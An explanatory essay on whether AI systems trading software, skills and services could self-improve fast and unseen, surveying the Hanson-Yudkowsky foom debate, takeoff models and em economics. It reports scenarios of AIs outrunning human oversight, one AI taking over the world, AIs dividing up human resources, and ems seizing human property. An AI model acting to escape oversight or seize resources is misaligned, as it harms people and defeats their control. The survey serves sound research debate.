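# Whether trade among AI systems could produce fast self-improvement that outsiders do not see

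## What the question asks

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system's improvements make it, or its successors, better at finding further improvements. Most writers on the subject have imagined one system improving itself. But a group of systems could also improve by exchanging software, skills and services, even if no member could get far alone. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about which of these to expect, and whether the change could come so fast that everyone else would notice only a sudden jump. Their posts later became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

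### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Quotations often omit that condition, but it appears in the full sentence, which Gizmodo reprinted.

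The explosion depends on repetition, which Good left implicit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Ord (2026) describes a first AI that builds a second, which builds a third, each better at AI research than the one before. The argument does not specify how large each improvement is. If the first round yields a gain of 10 percent, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, capability levels off about a fifth above its starting point. If every round yields as large a percentage gain as the last, capability keeps climbing, at a pace that depends on how long a round takes. Ord applies the term recursive self-improvement to loops that level off as well as to loops that explode, and to cases where people still do nearly all the work. This broad usage is safer because whether a given loop explodes is in dispute.

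Good compared the machine with individual people. But machines are built by large numbers of people who rely on each other's tools and knowledge, so a machine could outdo every individual engineer without outdoing the whole profession. Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, describes a version of this point from Magnus Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*. No single person could build a laptop, or even a pencil. Much of what people credit to the individual human mind comes from millions of people cooperating, using knowledge that earlier generations left them. If something similar holds for AI systems, an intelligence explosion could happen in a group of them rather than in a single system.

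### Takeoff and foom

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls a takeoff soft if it lasts years or decades and hard if it lasts minutes, days or months. The 2008 debaters used "foom" to mean a very fast takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky imagined it taking weeks or hours and producing an AI that could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades.

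How fast AI systems improve and how widely the gains spread are separate questions. In a local takeoff, one system or project pulls far ahead of all others. In a collective takeoff, many systems improve together by exchanging what they produce. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of the foom scenario objected to the "fast" part, while Hanson objected to the "local" part. Sotala describes how a collective takeoff might also be fast. AIs would first trade with people, then mostly with each other as their numbers grew, and might then "collectively foom off". Sotala adds that the outcome may or may not look different from the single-system version, depending on how long the community of AIs takes to grow.

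### Models, weights and agents

Whether one AI system can gain from another's work depends a good deal on how the systems store what they learn. A present-day AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a design called the architecture. Training sets the weights automatically. The model produces an output, a program measures how far it is from the target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. The weights store what the model learns, so anyone who copies them copies the model and its abilities. Developers can also transfer some of these abilities without copying the weights by training another model on the first model's outputs, which is called distillation.

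All of this takes compute, the computing power that developers need to train models, run them and test research ideas. An agent is a model that can pursue a task over many steps, for instance by running programs, searching the web or messaging other agents, whereas a plain chatbot stops after it answers.

In the 2008 debate, "cognitive content" meant the concepts, skills and habits of attention that a system has learned, as distinct from raw data and the design of the learner. Yudkowsky pointed out, for example, that a programmer in 2008 could get databases of recorded chess games, but no database of what a strong player had worked out from them. Hanson used "content" similarly, to mean anything inside the architecture "that helps you focus attention well", rather than bare facts such as that Paris is the capital of France.

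### What AI systems could trade

Trade here means any exchange in which one AI system gains from another's work, with or without money. Forms of trade differ in how much the receiving system keeps afterwards.

Of the things AI systems could trade, copies of weights or code give the recipient the most. If one developer's model translates Hungarian well, a second developer can load a copy of its weights and have an equally good translator the same afternoon. The original model still works as well as before, though it may lose its lead. Yudkowsky noted that many parties can use a good design at once unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that has seized a stock of computers can keep others from using them.

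Passing on learned skills or notes is a narrower kind of exchange. Suppose an agent spends a morning working out why a government website keeps rejecting a form, then writes instructions that let the next agent submit it successfully on the first attempt. The second agent has gained one skill but is no cleverer in general. Data gives the receiver even less, because the buyer of a million recorded chess games still has to learn from them.

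An agent can sell a service without passing on the ability to perform it. If one agent charges another to check a contract, the buyer has to pay again next time. Services still matter to the question because the service may be AI research. In *Paths to singleton*, the writer Ben Hoffman considers a project that keeps its algorithms secret and rents out its AI. Rivals with money could hire that AI to help build their own, and the result would in practice look much like a market in which the algorithms were for sale.

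AI systems that trade with people for hardware are trading outside their own group. They might write software for human customers and spend the earnings on chips, which take time to make and ship. Hoffman distinguishes such purchases from self-improvement because AI projects do much of their algorithmic work themselves but mostly buy their computing capacity. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* makes a related distinction among three feedback loops. In the first, AI develops better AI software, which includes training methods, synthetic training data and better ways to use compute while a model runs. In the second, AI designs better chips, and in the third, AI and robots build more of them. Only the software loop can run without new hardware, so a group that trades only software could in principle improve much faster than one that has to order chips.

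### Four claims

The idea of fast, unseen improvement through trade bundles together several claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next:

- A group of AI systems can improve itself by exchange.
- Exchange makes the group improve faster than its members would alone.
- The process is fast by human standards.
- Outsiders do not see it until late.

The group can improve itself only if its exchanges help make better AI. In Hanson's simple picture, one type of tool "aids" another if people use it when improving the other. This aid can run in a circle, from A to B to C to D and back to A, and the tools improve quickly when the circle is short and its links are strong. Agents that sell each other translations and bookkeeping will get more done, but their trade will not form such a circle.

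Whether exchange speeds up self-improvement depends on what it is compared with. Ten systems that share their findings will probably improve faster than ten that each rediscover everything. They might still improve more slowly than one system with the compute of all ten, which has no partners to wait for. Vadim Kosoy, in a comment under Sotala's essay, argued that the abilities of a society scale much worse than linearly with its size, because communication and coordination hold it back. If so, a group could gain a great deal from trade and still be an inefficient use of the compute.

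Takeoff labels can mislead about speed. Sotala quotes J. Storrs Hall's paper *Engineering Utopia*, which describes a hypothetical networked AI community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. Sotala presents this as a possible hard takeoff, but ten years counts as soft on LessWrong's definition, and people living through it would have years to notice. A commenter on Sotala's essay thought that slow manufacturing and transport would rule out takeoffs of minutes or days, and might stretch the process over several decades if progress depended heavily on physical experiments.

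In the claim about outsiders, "late" is best taken to mean too late to slow or steer what is happening. Speed makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because a fast process can happen in full view. Slow processes can also go unseen for years if they happen in a locked building. In the scenario that Hanson took Yudkowsky to fear, the AI's growth would be both fast and unnoticed. Within a few weeks, a single AI would go from "weak and unnoticed" to strong enough to take over the world, with no stage in between at which it was weak but visible.

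The answer to the whole question is yes only if all four claims are true, so a yes can be no more probable than the least probable claim. A no is not necessarily reassuring, because a collective takeoff that lasted five years and was visible to outsiders could still get out of control.

### Outside what?

The outsiders include every human, even the engineers who run the group of AIs, so if the engineers lose track, nobody is following what the AIs do. Hall had this situation in mind in the passage that Sotala quotes, which calls real-time human oversight of AI communities "infeasible" because a "cultural revolution" could overtake a networked community in minutes.

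Competitors, customers and most regulators are outside the company that runs the AIs. Hanson's posts open with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It sells a few minor patents, keeps the main improvements for its own tool developers, and stays closed until it can "suddenly burst out" and dominate most industries. UberTool's staff would have seen all the progress along the way, but everyone else would see a sudden jump. A milder version of this happens whenever a company shows the public finished models and keeps its work in progress private. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could enlarge the step from one release to the next, so that society would lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of systems of intermediate power.

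Finally, the general public might learn of fast self-improvement months after a company has briefed government officials and independent researchers. Public surprise would then be poor evidence that the process had gone unnoticed, because the people best placed to act on it would have known.

It also matters why outsiders fail to see the self-improvement. UberTool's progress is hidden because outsiders cannot get at the evidence. A community of agents whose every message is logged is visible, but people may not understand what they are looking at. Sotala gives the example of a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. If it hired a human for an hour's task, the wait would feel like a month and a half. At that ratio, a person would need nearly three years to think through one day of the mind's thinking at the same level of detail. Disclosure rules can make a closed company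 release its evidence, but they do little for people who already have the logs and cannot keep up with them.

### Three positions

Two of the three main answers come from the 2008 exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky described an economy of AIs that trade knowledge and skills, but expected improvement to stay inside one system instead. Hanson replied that systems that share their improvements beat those that don't. He gave a chance of under 1 percent that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and understood Yudkowsky to give over 10 percent. The third answer, which draws on present-day groups of agents, is that the first superintelligence will be a group of AIs rather than any one member of it.

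## Yudkowsky's case that improvement stays inside one system

Yudkowsky gave his main argument against a collective takeoff in *Permitted Possibilities, and Locality*, a post from 3 December 2008. He argued against the scenario he believed Hanson thought most likely, in which many AIs trade knowledge and even skills. Each AI is at least as good as people in the one field its makers trained it for, and much weaker elsewhere. None could get far alone, but together with their owners and the surrounding economy they foom, and the benefits spread to trading partners across the world. Growth looks much as it does today, but with a shorter doubling time.

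Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen. He warned that he might be attacking a straw man, because his summary of Hanson's view was a guess and Hanson had earlier misread him in the same way. The scenario also has several separable parts, so an argument against specialized AIs, for instance, does not count against trade among general ones.

### A whole mind behind each skill

Yudkowsky doubted that the specialists could exist. He argued that a human ability is the product of many parts of the brain passing information to one another, much as a toaster is the product of a whole economy. We would not expect an economy to be able to make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Likewise, he thought an AI that did biology research roughly as people do, forming hypotheses and planning over long periods, would need a general mind that could learn other jobs. He made an exception for machines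 like the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat people using inhuman methods that worked only for chess.

The evidence since then mostly favors him. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 configurations of leading AI models, each with scores on twelve benchmarks ranging from academic questions to paid professional work. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on all the others, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation in scores. If AI systems were specialists, a high score in one field would be little help in predicting scores in the rest. However, part of the pattern arises because newer models are better at everything, and a leaderboard of general models would leave out narrow systems. Zhu also found that several dimensions predicted a model's score on a withheld benchmark slightly better than one did, at least with the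 best-fitting statistical methods.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) likewise found that one number per model predicts its results well, with some exceptions. It cites an analysis in which the next most important dimension was "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics that is common among Anthropic's Claude models. That is a much milder division of labor than the one in Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson.

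General systems have also replaced some hand-made specialization. OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, compared o1-ioi, which relied on contest strategies written by engineers, with the later o3, which had no such help. During training o3 developed complex strategies of its own, and it performed better. Drexler favors specialized AI, but in *Orchestrating Intelligence* he concedes that training models on everything at once "has proved unexpectedly powerful". He thinks this is partly because specialized models need doctors or engineers who can choose the data and judge the outputs, and AI companies find it easier to spend money than to organize such people.

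The LessWrong essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* goes further and asks why general AIs would "remain separate enough to need trade". Some commenters replied that even a general model needs information about the specific job it is doing. If one copy of a model spent a month on a hospital's records and another spent it on chip layouts, each would know things the other didn't. They could trade to avoid repeating work, even though either could have done the other's job. So the toaster argument counts against a population of narrow specialists but does not rule out trade.

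### Two AIs and an apple

Yudkowsky's objection to trade itself was that AIs cannot easily transfer what they have learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it. Even if both run the same source code, neither can simply load the other's thoughts, because the two sets are "effectively written in a different language". The AIs could start a common language by looking at one apple together and matching their concepts, but this takes work, and far more if their architectures differ. An AI would usually find it easier to take raw examples and relearn from them. Cheaper computing makes relearning even more attractive.

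Yudkowsky was generalizing from the AI field of 2008. The designs presented at conferences differed so much that he could hardly imagine any two exchanging facts, let alone skills, and he left it to others to argue that this would change. Hanson later replied, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to how well AI systems performed.

Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions. AIs that shared one design might, with a fair amount of work, be able to exchange what they learned if their programmers had built them to do so. He also thought translation problems would probably not stop superintelligences.

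A company now normally runs huge numbers of copies of a single model, and because the copies have the same weights, they start with the same concepts. The apple problem could return if the copies went on learning separately. A commenter on the left-brain essay pointed out that if each copy adjusted its own weights as it worked, one copy might no longer be able to load what another had learned. Written notes would avoid this, but a note's meaning can depend on how its writer uses words.

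Developers can transfer abilities between models of different designs through distillation, which trains one model on examples produced by another. This is close to the relearning from examples that Yudkowsky expected instead of trade, but because the examples come from another AI, they can carry much of what it has worked out. Abilities can therefore spread between systems even if loading another system's thoughts directly is as hard as he believed.

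### Selling an improvement

Yudkowsky argued that changes to an AI's code would be as hard to trade as its concepts. An AI that finds a better way to store memories can rewrite its own memory routine, but someone has to adapt the change before it can be sold to an AI with different code. He therefore expected improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, to stay inside the AI where they arose. He made an exception for abstract insights. A new general algorithm for a task that many minds perform might be well worth selling, though he noted that few algorithms had ever come into general use.

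An inventor may still sell an improvement that is easier to use in the system where it was invented, since selling software does not stop the seller from using it. Yudkowsky himself later described how this could favor trade. His 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives the example of Stephen King, who sells a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping it to himself. With enough buyers, even an expensive adaptation is profitable. The left-brain essay, which otherwise sides with Yudkowsky, says that rival AI companies quickly absorb any innovation one of them makes. A commenter objected that fitting someone else's software into a system is expensive and exposes the buyer to tampering.

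His remaining argument was about timing. To trade insights, AIs would have to understand what an algorithm is for and how to build it into themselves. AIs that understood this much could do AI theory, and in *Hard Takeoff*, posted the day before, Yudkowsky had said he expected this ability to set off the real foom. AIs without it would struggle to trade improvements, and by the time many AIs had it, the first to get there should already have taken off.

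The dilemma holds only if takeoff follows quickly once one AI can do AI theory. If there is a long delay, other AIs acquire the ability too and have something to trade. Events in 2026 suggest that AIs acquire the ability gradually. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI was using AI to speed up its AI research. Yudkowsky could reply that helping with research is well short of mastering the theory, and that the threshold still lies ahead. But while AIs can do only part of the work, several companies can have AIs that contribute to research, and his argument needed to rule out that overlap.

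The 2008 post allowed for a slower course, in which programmers with only partial insight might smoothly improve an AI that could not improve itself, perhaps as far as average human ability. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. The language models of the early 2020s improved in much this way, as their developers added data and compute.

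### Groups that have to talk

Even where trade is possible, it may be a poor substitute for a larger mind. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected a single scientist who had read every paper in a field, and could connect their contents, to do far better than a thousand scientists who had read them all only between them. He also noted that a human skull has about four times the capacity of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together are not equal to one human.

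The comparison between people and chimpanzees leaves out how much people learn from one another. In a later written discussion with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo argued that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of humanity's rise. He meant this as a reason to doubt that AIs would rise in the same way, since nothing similar would happen during their training. But if he is right about the cause, some of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from knowledge passing between brains, so the gap is weaker evidence for the power of one big brain.

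In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky also used a chess match as an example. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, played a "World Team" over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's rough count, Kasparov's brain had 10^14 connections between neurons, while the team's brains had 10^18 in total. He attributed the team's loss to how little information the players could exchange. Nobody on the team could analyze a position and then copy that state of mind into a hundred others to explore variations, so they had to talk instead.

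Yudkowsky later added the correction that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online forum during the game, so he could follow its thinking without revealing his own. Yudkowsky accepted that this weakened the evidence "substantially". Most of the voters were also not strong players, so we can infer little from the match about how a team of 5,000 masters would have done.

Yudkowsky observed that AIs in the World Team's place could have copied chess skill from one member to the others and so made better use of their numbers. But according to the apple argument, learned content is difficult to transfer between AIs. Groups of AIs may scale as badly as human ones if they cannot pass on what they learn, but if they can, the World Team is a poor guide to them. Yudkowsky made a similar concession about science. He believed that adding scientists speeds up discovery very little, but he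 mostly blamed human institutions, whose faults a society of AIs need not share.

AIs that could exchange everything might also stop being a group. In *Re: One or more AIs??* (2004), a note he wrote to Drexler in 2003, Yudkowsky imagined messengers who could merge their bodies. Suppose a messenger has three vital organs, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing on the road. One messenger gets through 73 percent of the time, and at least one of two separate messengers gets through 93 percent of the time. A merged messenger with two of each organ fails only if both copies of the same organ fail, so it gets through 97 percent of the time. People send several messengers, or hire several scientists, because they cannot make one big one. On this view, whether a system is many AIs or one is partly a matter of description, and a takeoff among closely linked copies of a model could reasonably count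 as either local or collective.

### What would make a takeoff local

The 2013 report also explains why trade matters to locality. Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge does not pull further and further ahead of the rest. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at 3, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans did leave the other apes behind, because their genetic improvements could not cross into chimpanzees. He then described two extreme cases, which differ in several ways at once:

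| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too varied to share content or code | Similar enough to trade both freely |
| Projects | Few, and the leaders publish little | Very many, and selling an innovation pays better than hiding it |
| Main source of an AI's gains | Its own work | The whole economy of AIs, or published research |
| AIs on more hardware | Stay unified | Split into parts with their own goals |
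| Laggards | A seven-day gap becomes decisive | Catch up on cheap knowledge |

A real case could combine factors from both columns. But Yudkowsky thought that one factor, the return on reinvested improvements, could override all the others. If some trick led to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, no rival would find it in the same five seconds, no matter how open the field had been.

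Yudkowsky still leaned toward the local case, mainly because he expected very high returns and therefore fast improvement. His 2008 argument had relied heavily on the incompatibility of AI designs, but this was now a lesser reason. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and this, together with Hanson's arguments, had persuaded him that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". He added that policy might determine the outcome if the two possibilities were close.

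### If the AIs did trade

In the 2008 post Yudkowsky also considered the possibility that he was wrong about trade, and that diverse AIs could share content, code and insights, with each getting most of its improvements from the others. "The humans are not out of the woods," he wrote. An algorithm that passes easily from one AI to another cannot pass into a human brain, which nobody designed for upgrades and whose neurons fire at most a hundred times a second. Even uploads, human minds running as software, would be very hard to improve, because their code would be a huge undocumented tangle. The foom would leave people behind, like a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt any of the new technology.

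The usual reason to expect an AI to trade rather than improve alone is comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the stronger one gains most by concentrating on the work where its lead is greatest. Yudkowsky answered that employers must also train and supervise workers and check their results. If this costs more than the work is worth, the worker stays unemployed. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person would not spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to someone whose answer would be slow and probably wrong.

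People might still grow rich as owners of AIs without becoming any cleverer, provided the AIs respected their property. In his note to Drexler, Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that they would. He described one AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If they are about equally strong, they may split the solar system instead of fighting, and both get more if they also divide up whatever humans are using. Their bargain would not protect humans who had nothing to offer in return. How closely real AIs would resemble this pair is a separate dispute, but people could fall behind in ability even if the AIs honored every contract.

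Yudkowsky saw a good outcome for people only if AIs wanted to help them as an end in itself. In that case, a collective takeoff might be more forgiving than a local one, where everything depends on the AI that wins. He estimated in 2013 that one friendly AI among a million cooperating ones might secure a millionth of the universe for human purposes, which he considered a large amount.

### Critical mass and warning

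Yudkowsky also denied that a collective foom would be gradual enough for people to react. His model was the first nuclear reactor, which he had described a few days earlier in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team piled up uranium and graphite under a stadium at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The number k is how many further splits each split causes on average. At k = 0.9994, one split leads to about 1,700 in all, and then the chain dies out. At k = 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, the reaction grows until something stops it. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, doubling every two minutes. For an AI, k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, and a small increase in k from just below 1 to just above it could turn a process that dies out into one that grows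 explosively.

The reaction took two minutes to double because uranium releases a few of its neutrons late. Most, called prompt neutrons, come out at once, but a few arrive seconds later, and a reaction that needs those few to keep going grows slowly. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, puts the margin for this slow growth at 0.65 percent. Beyond that, the prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction, and it grows too fast for anyone to control. Yudkowsky wrote that a sphere of plutonium in this state could double its output in a tenth of a second even with k = 1.0006. That figure fits a reactor like Fermi's, where a generation of prompt neutrons takes about 100 microseconds, going by the timescales in Denker's *nuclear reactions*. In a weapon, a generation takes a few nanoseconds, and output would double within millionths of a second. The correction strengthens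 his point that people "can't count on warning, or time to react".

The comparison with the uranium pile supports a sudden takeoff much better than a local one. No single lump of uranium in the pile could sustain a reaction. The pile went critical because neutrons passed from lump to lump, and each new layer of bricks raised k. A group of AIs could behave the same way if each improvement led, on average, to less than one further improvement when its inventor kept it and to more than one when others could build on it.

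Fermi had warning because each time his team pulled the control rod out further, the radiation rose and then leveled off, and he had calculated which pull would be the last. *If Anyone Builds It* credits the safe outcome to this understanding and argues that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. Yudkowsky also admitted that the analogy was inexact. A pile repeats the same reaction, whereas a self-improving AI has to find a new improvement every time, so its k could fall as the easy ones ran out. In 2013 he also suggested that if AIs had to wait for new instruments and machinery before progressing further, those delays might act like the late neutrons and keep a takeoff slow enough for people to follow.

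## Hanson's case that shared improvement wins

Yudkowsky had argued that AI designs were too varied for AIs to trade what they had learned. Hanson replied three days later, in *Shared AI Wins* (6 December 2008), that almost every new technology starts out varied. Early engineers built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Unbuilt designs vary even more, because nothing has forced a choice between them. Once working versions exist, people find out which do better, and the popular ones become more useful because they are popular. A car that suits the existing roads, filling stations and repair shops is worth more than a cleverer one that doesn't. Competitors end up working on small variations of a common design, and the few who stick with an odd one become marginal.

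The variety at AI conferences did not impress Hanson, because researchers there wanted to publish papers and gained little from compatibility. Commercial programmers, by contrast, try hard to match standards and reuse code. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, where Yudkowsky agreed that they were picturing different things. He expected the first AI that really worked to be a one-of-a-kind prototype from a research project. Hanson expected a large industry of smart machines with compatible parts, whose makers shared improvements with each other.

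Standards let a group accumulate improvements. "Loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups," Hanson wrote, provided the groups can share. His example at Jane Street was a programming language, which improves faster when it has more users to improve it. Yudkowsky said he suspected that their hosts used their own language. Someone in the audience called it esoteric rather than proprietary, and Hanson conceded that a firm with its own tool can tailor it, but has fewer people to improve it. A lone project can therefore still succeed if its advantage is big enough to offset everyone else's combined work.

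### What a baby is born with

The more an AI has to know, the harder it is for a developer working alone to assemble it all. Hanson thought that a capable mind consists mostly of accumulated content, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data, data processed by its parents, or standardized data. Hanson replied that the baby gets raw data and has a good architecture, but its genes also encode a lot about which patterns to expect. Its parents then direct its attention to useful things and tell it a great deal.

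Yudkowsky replied that he imagined an AI in much the same way, but with far less built in at the start. Programmers would write some of what evolution gives the baby, and the AI would work out more as it ran. They would have to include basic rules of reasoning such as Bayes' rule, which specifies how far evidence should shift a belief. Hanson was happy to include Bayes' rule but didn't think it would get an AI very far without "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". By the end they differed mainly over quantities.

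At Jane Street, Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the whole human body has only about 30,000 genes, and he guessed that perhaps ten major insights still separated researchers from understanding it. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is a good city because of thousands of particular things rather than its street plan. He said a better-planned city in an empty desert would attract few residents. He also cited Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It improved for a while and then stopped, in Lenat's view because it had too little knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that Lenat had gone on to build Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered common sense, and Cyc had not taken off either. Hanson said that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough, which may be true but makes his claim hard to test.

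Even if Hanson was right about content, an AI may not need trading partners to get it. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could download much of what people know from the internet, and developers later did something close to this when they trained language models on vast amounts of text. But a lone project cannot get what its rivals have just learned and kept to themselves this way, so the case for trade depends mostly on how much new content matters.

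### Dependence on others

Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, had already made a broader version of the argument. He thought futurists had a bias toward autarky, or doing without trade, perhaps because our distant ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. Space enthusiasts imagined colonies that could import almost nothing from Earth, though a self-sufficient town in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants one. Others imagined a factory the size of a refrigerator that could make any product atom by atom. Hanson noted that control over atoms would directly cheapen only manufacturing equipment, which accounted for about 5 percent of GDP. To get the remaining savings, someone would have to automate all of manufacturing, including quality control and waste handling, inside that one small factory.

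Another of Hanson's examples was a local takeoff, which requires a field where progress depends only on work inside that field, so that a small group can keep advancing alone. The field must also be powerful enough for that group to overtake everyone else. Hanson knew of no such technology. Smaller chips, for instance, keep getting harder to design, and a richer world can spend more on the problem. AI software probably comes closer, because it can improve without new hardware.

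Hanson found some support in history. At Jane Street he said that Edinburgh did not take over the world during the Industrial Revolution because other places could copy it and the early industrial regions needed one another. Farming spread about half through farmers taking new land and half through their neighbors copying them. Early humans did displace their rivals, and Hanson, much as Yudkowsky later would, attributed this to how little the species could share. But Yudkowsky thought the displacement by early humans was the better model for AI.

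### Leaks and secrets

A lead matters less when a group gets most of its improvements from others. Yudkowsky described emulated researchers who think 10,000 times as fast as people, so a lead of fifty minutes gives them almost a year of thinking time. If they started with a trick that made them 50 percent faster, they might find several more before anyone caught up. But he conceded that the advantage would not compound much if most of the research each group used came from outside. Suppose a lab makes a tenth of its own improvements and imports the rest. A trick that makes its own researchers 50 percent faster then speeds up its overall progress by only 5 percent.

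Hanson expected this kind of mixing because secrets leak between companies in most industries. A software company that locates in Silicon Valley accepts losing some secrets through departing employees in return for learning other companies' secrets. A team with thirty insights that its rivals lack isn't far ahead if they have thirty that it lacks. Yudkowsky objected that leaking is closer to publication than to trade. He knew of no firms that exchanged research with each other while withholding it from outsiders, and he thought an organization willing to pay for secrecy could keep its secrets, as the US National Security Agency does.

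The joke exposes a gap in Hanson's argument. A project that takes in everything others leak and leaks nothing itself has the group's improvements plus its own. Hanson's best answer, from 2014, is that a project which hides its gains also gives up the income from selling them. That loss would restrain a firm that depends on sales more than one backed by patient investors or a government.

### An economy that doubles in weeks

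None of this makes Hanson a believer in slow growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a model to estimates of world output over the past two million years. In the model, output doubles at a steady rate for a very long time, until a much faster mode of growth takes over:

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
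| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

In the model, industry's doubling time is shorter than the world economy's actual fifteen years or so because the present falls partway through a slow transition to industry. Hanson combined an old mode x with a new mode y using the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two add up. When a is large, total output follows whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is abrupt. When a is just above 0, the switch is gradual. The best-fit value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson interpreted this to mean that farming replaced hunting, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

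Each growth mode grew over a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson compared three past jumps, including the one from animal brain growth to human population growth. If the next jump matched one of these, output would then double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which one it matched.

These figures are less precise than they look. A plain sum of four growth modes fitted the history almost as well as Hanson's preferred model, and it gave doubling times ranging from under three weeks to four years. Hanson also tried both models on data that stopped in 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. The record makes another large jump believable, but it is weak evidence for any particular speed.

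Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson proposed that the cause would be a machine that could replace human labor. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such a machine would affect nearly everything. He expected it to be an emulation, or em, copied from a particular person's brain. The first might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy only thousands.

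Growth would then speed up for several reasons. Companies could make workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. The workers would keep getting cheaper, because computing costs fall faster than the economy grows. Faster growth would also bring more money and users to computing, which would improve it further. None of this requires the ems to be smarter than people. Hanson's takeoff could therefore come from a feedback loop across the whole economy, even if none of the machines were brilliant AI researchers.

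Hanson projected that economic growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, after which the economy would double in a week to a month. But if the economy starts with a doubling time of fifteen years, those factors give about three weeks to three months. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), the economy doubles in less than a month and the era lasts a year or two. By 2023 he was a little more cautious and wrote of doublings every few months or faster, after a transition of roughly a decade.

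Growth like this would look sudden to people even if nobody hid anything. In the 1998 paper, Hanson described a case in which the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041. That year it raises the growth rate by 6 percent of its previous value, for example from 5 percent to 5.3 percent, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary good year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. If an economy doubled every month, a law that took a year to pass would take effect in an economy about 4,000 times larger than when drafting began.

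The ems might not find the growth sudden. To an em that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, an economy that doubles every month would seem to take 83 years to double. Hanson expected fast machine minds to take over key positions of authority while slow human committees and regulators lost influence. He also thought that such rapid growth would favor local production over long-distance shipping. This is in some tension with *Dreams of Autarky*, although ideas would still travel just as quickly.

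### Who would own the gains

Hanson thought people could do well out of this as owners. Human wages might fall below what a person needs to live on, since ems could work for the price of a little space and electricity. But people who owned land, or businesses that built or supplied the machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. If the economy doubled every month, a $1,000 investment would grow to about $4 million in a year. People with no savings would gain nothing this way unless somebody shared with them.

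All of it depends on the ems respecting human property. Hanson hoped they would, because they might share legal and financial systems with people and have social ties to them. The economist Bryan Caplan doubted this. Writing for Econlib (2016), he pointed out that the humans in Hanson's scenario hold most of the wealth while contributing nothing to the economy, and that the ems vastly outnumber them. In a further exchange on Econlib (2016), he calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance would be around 40 percent per human year, because ems live through millennia in that time.

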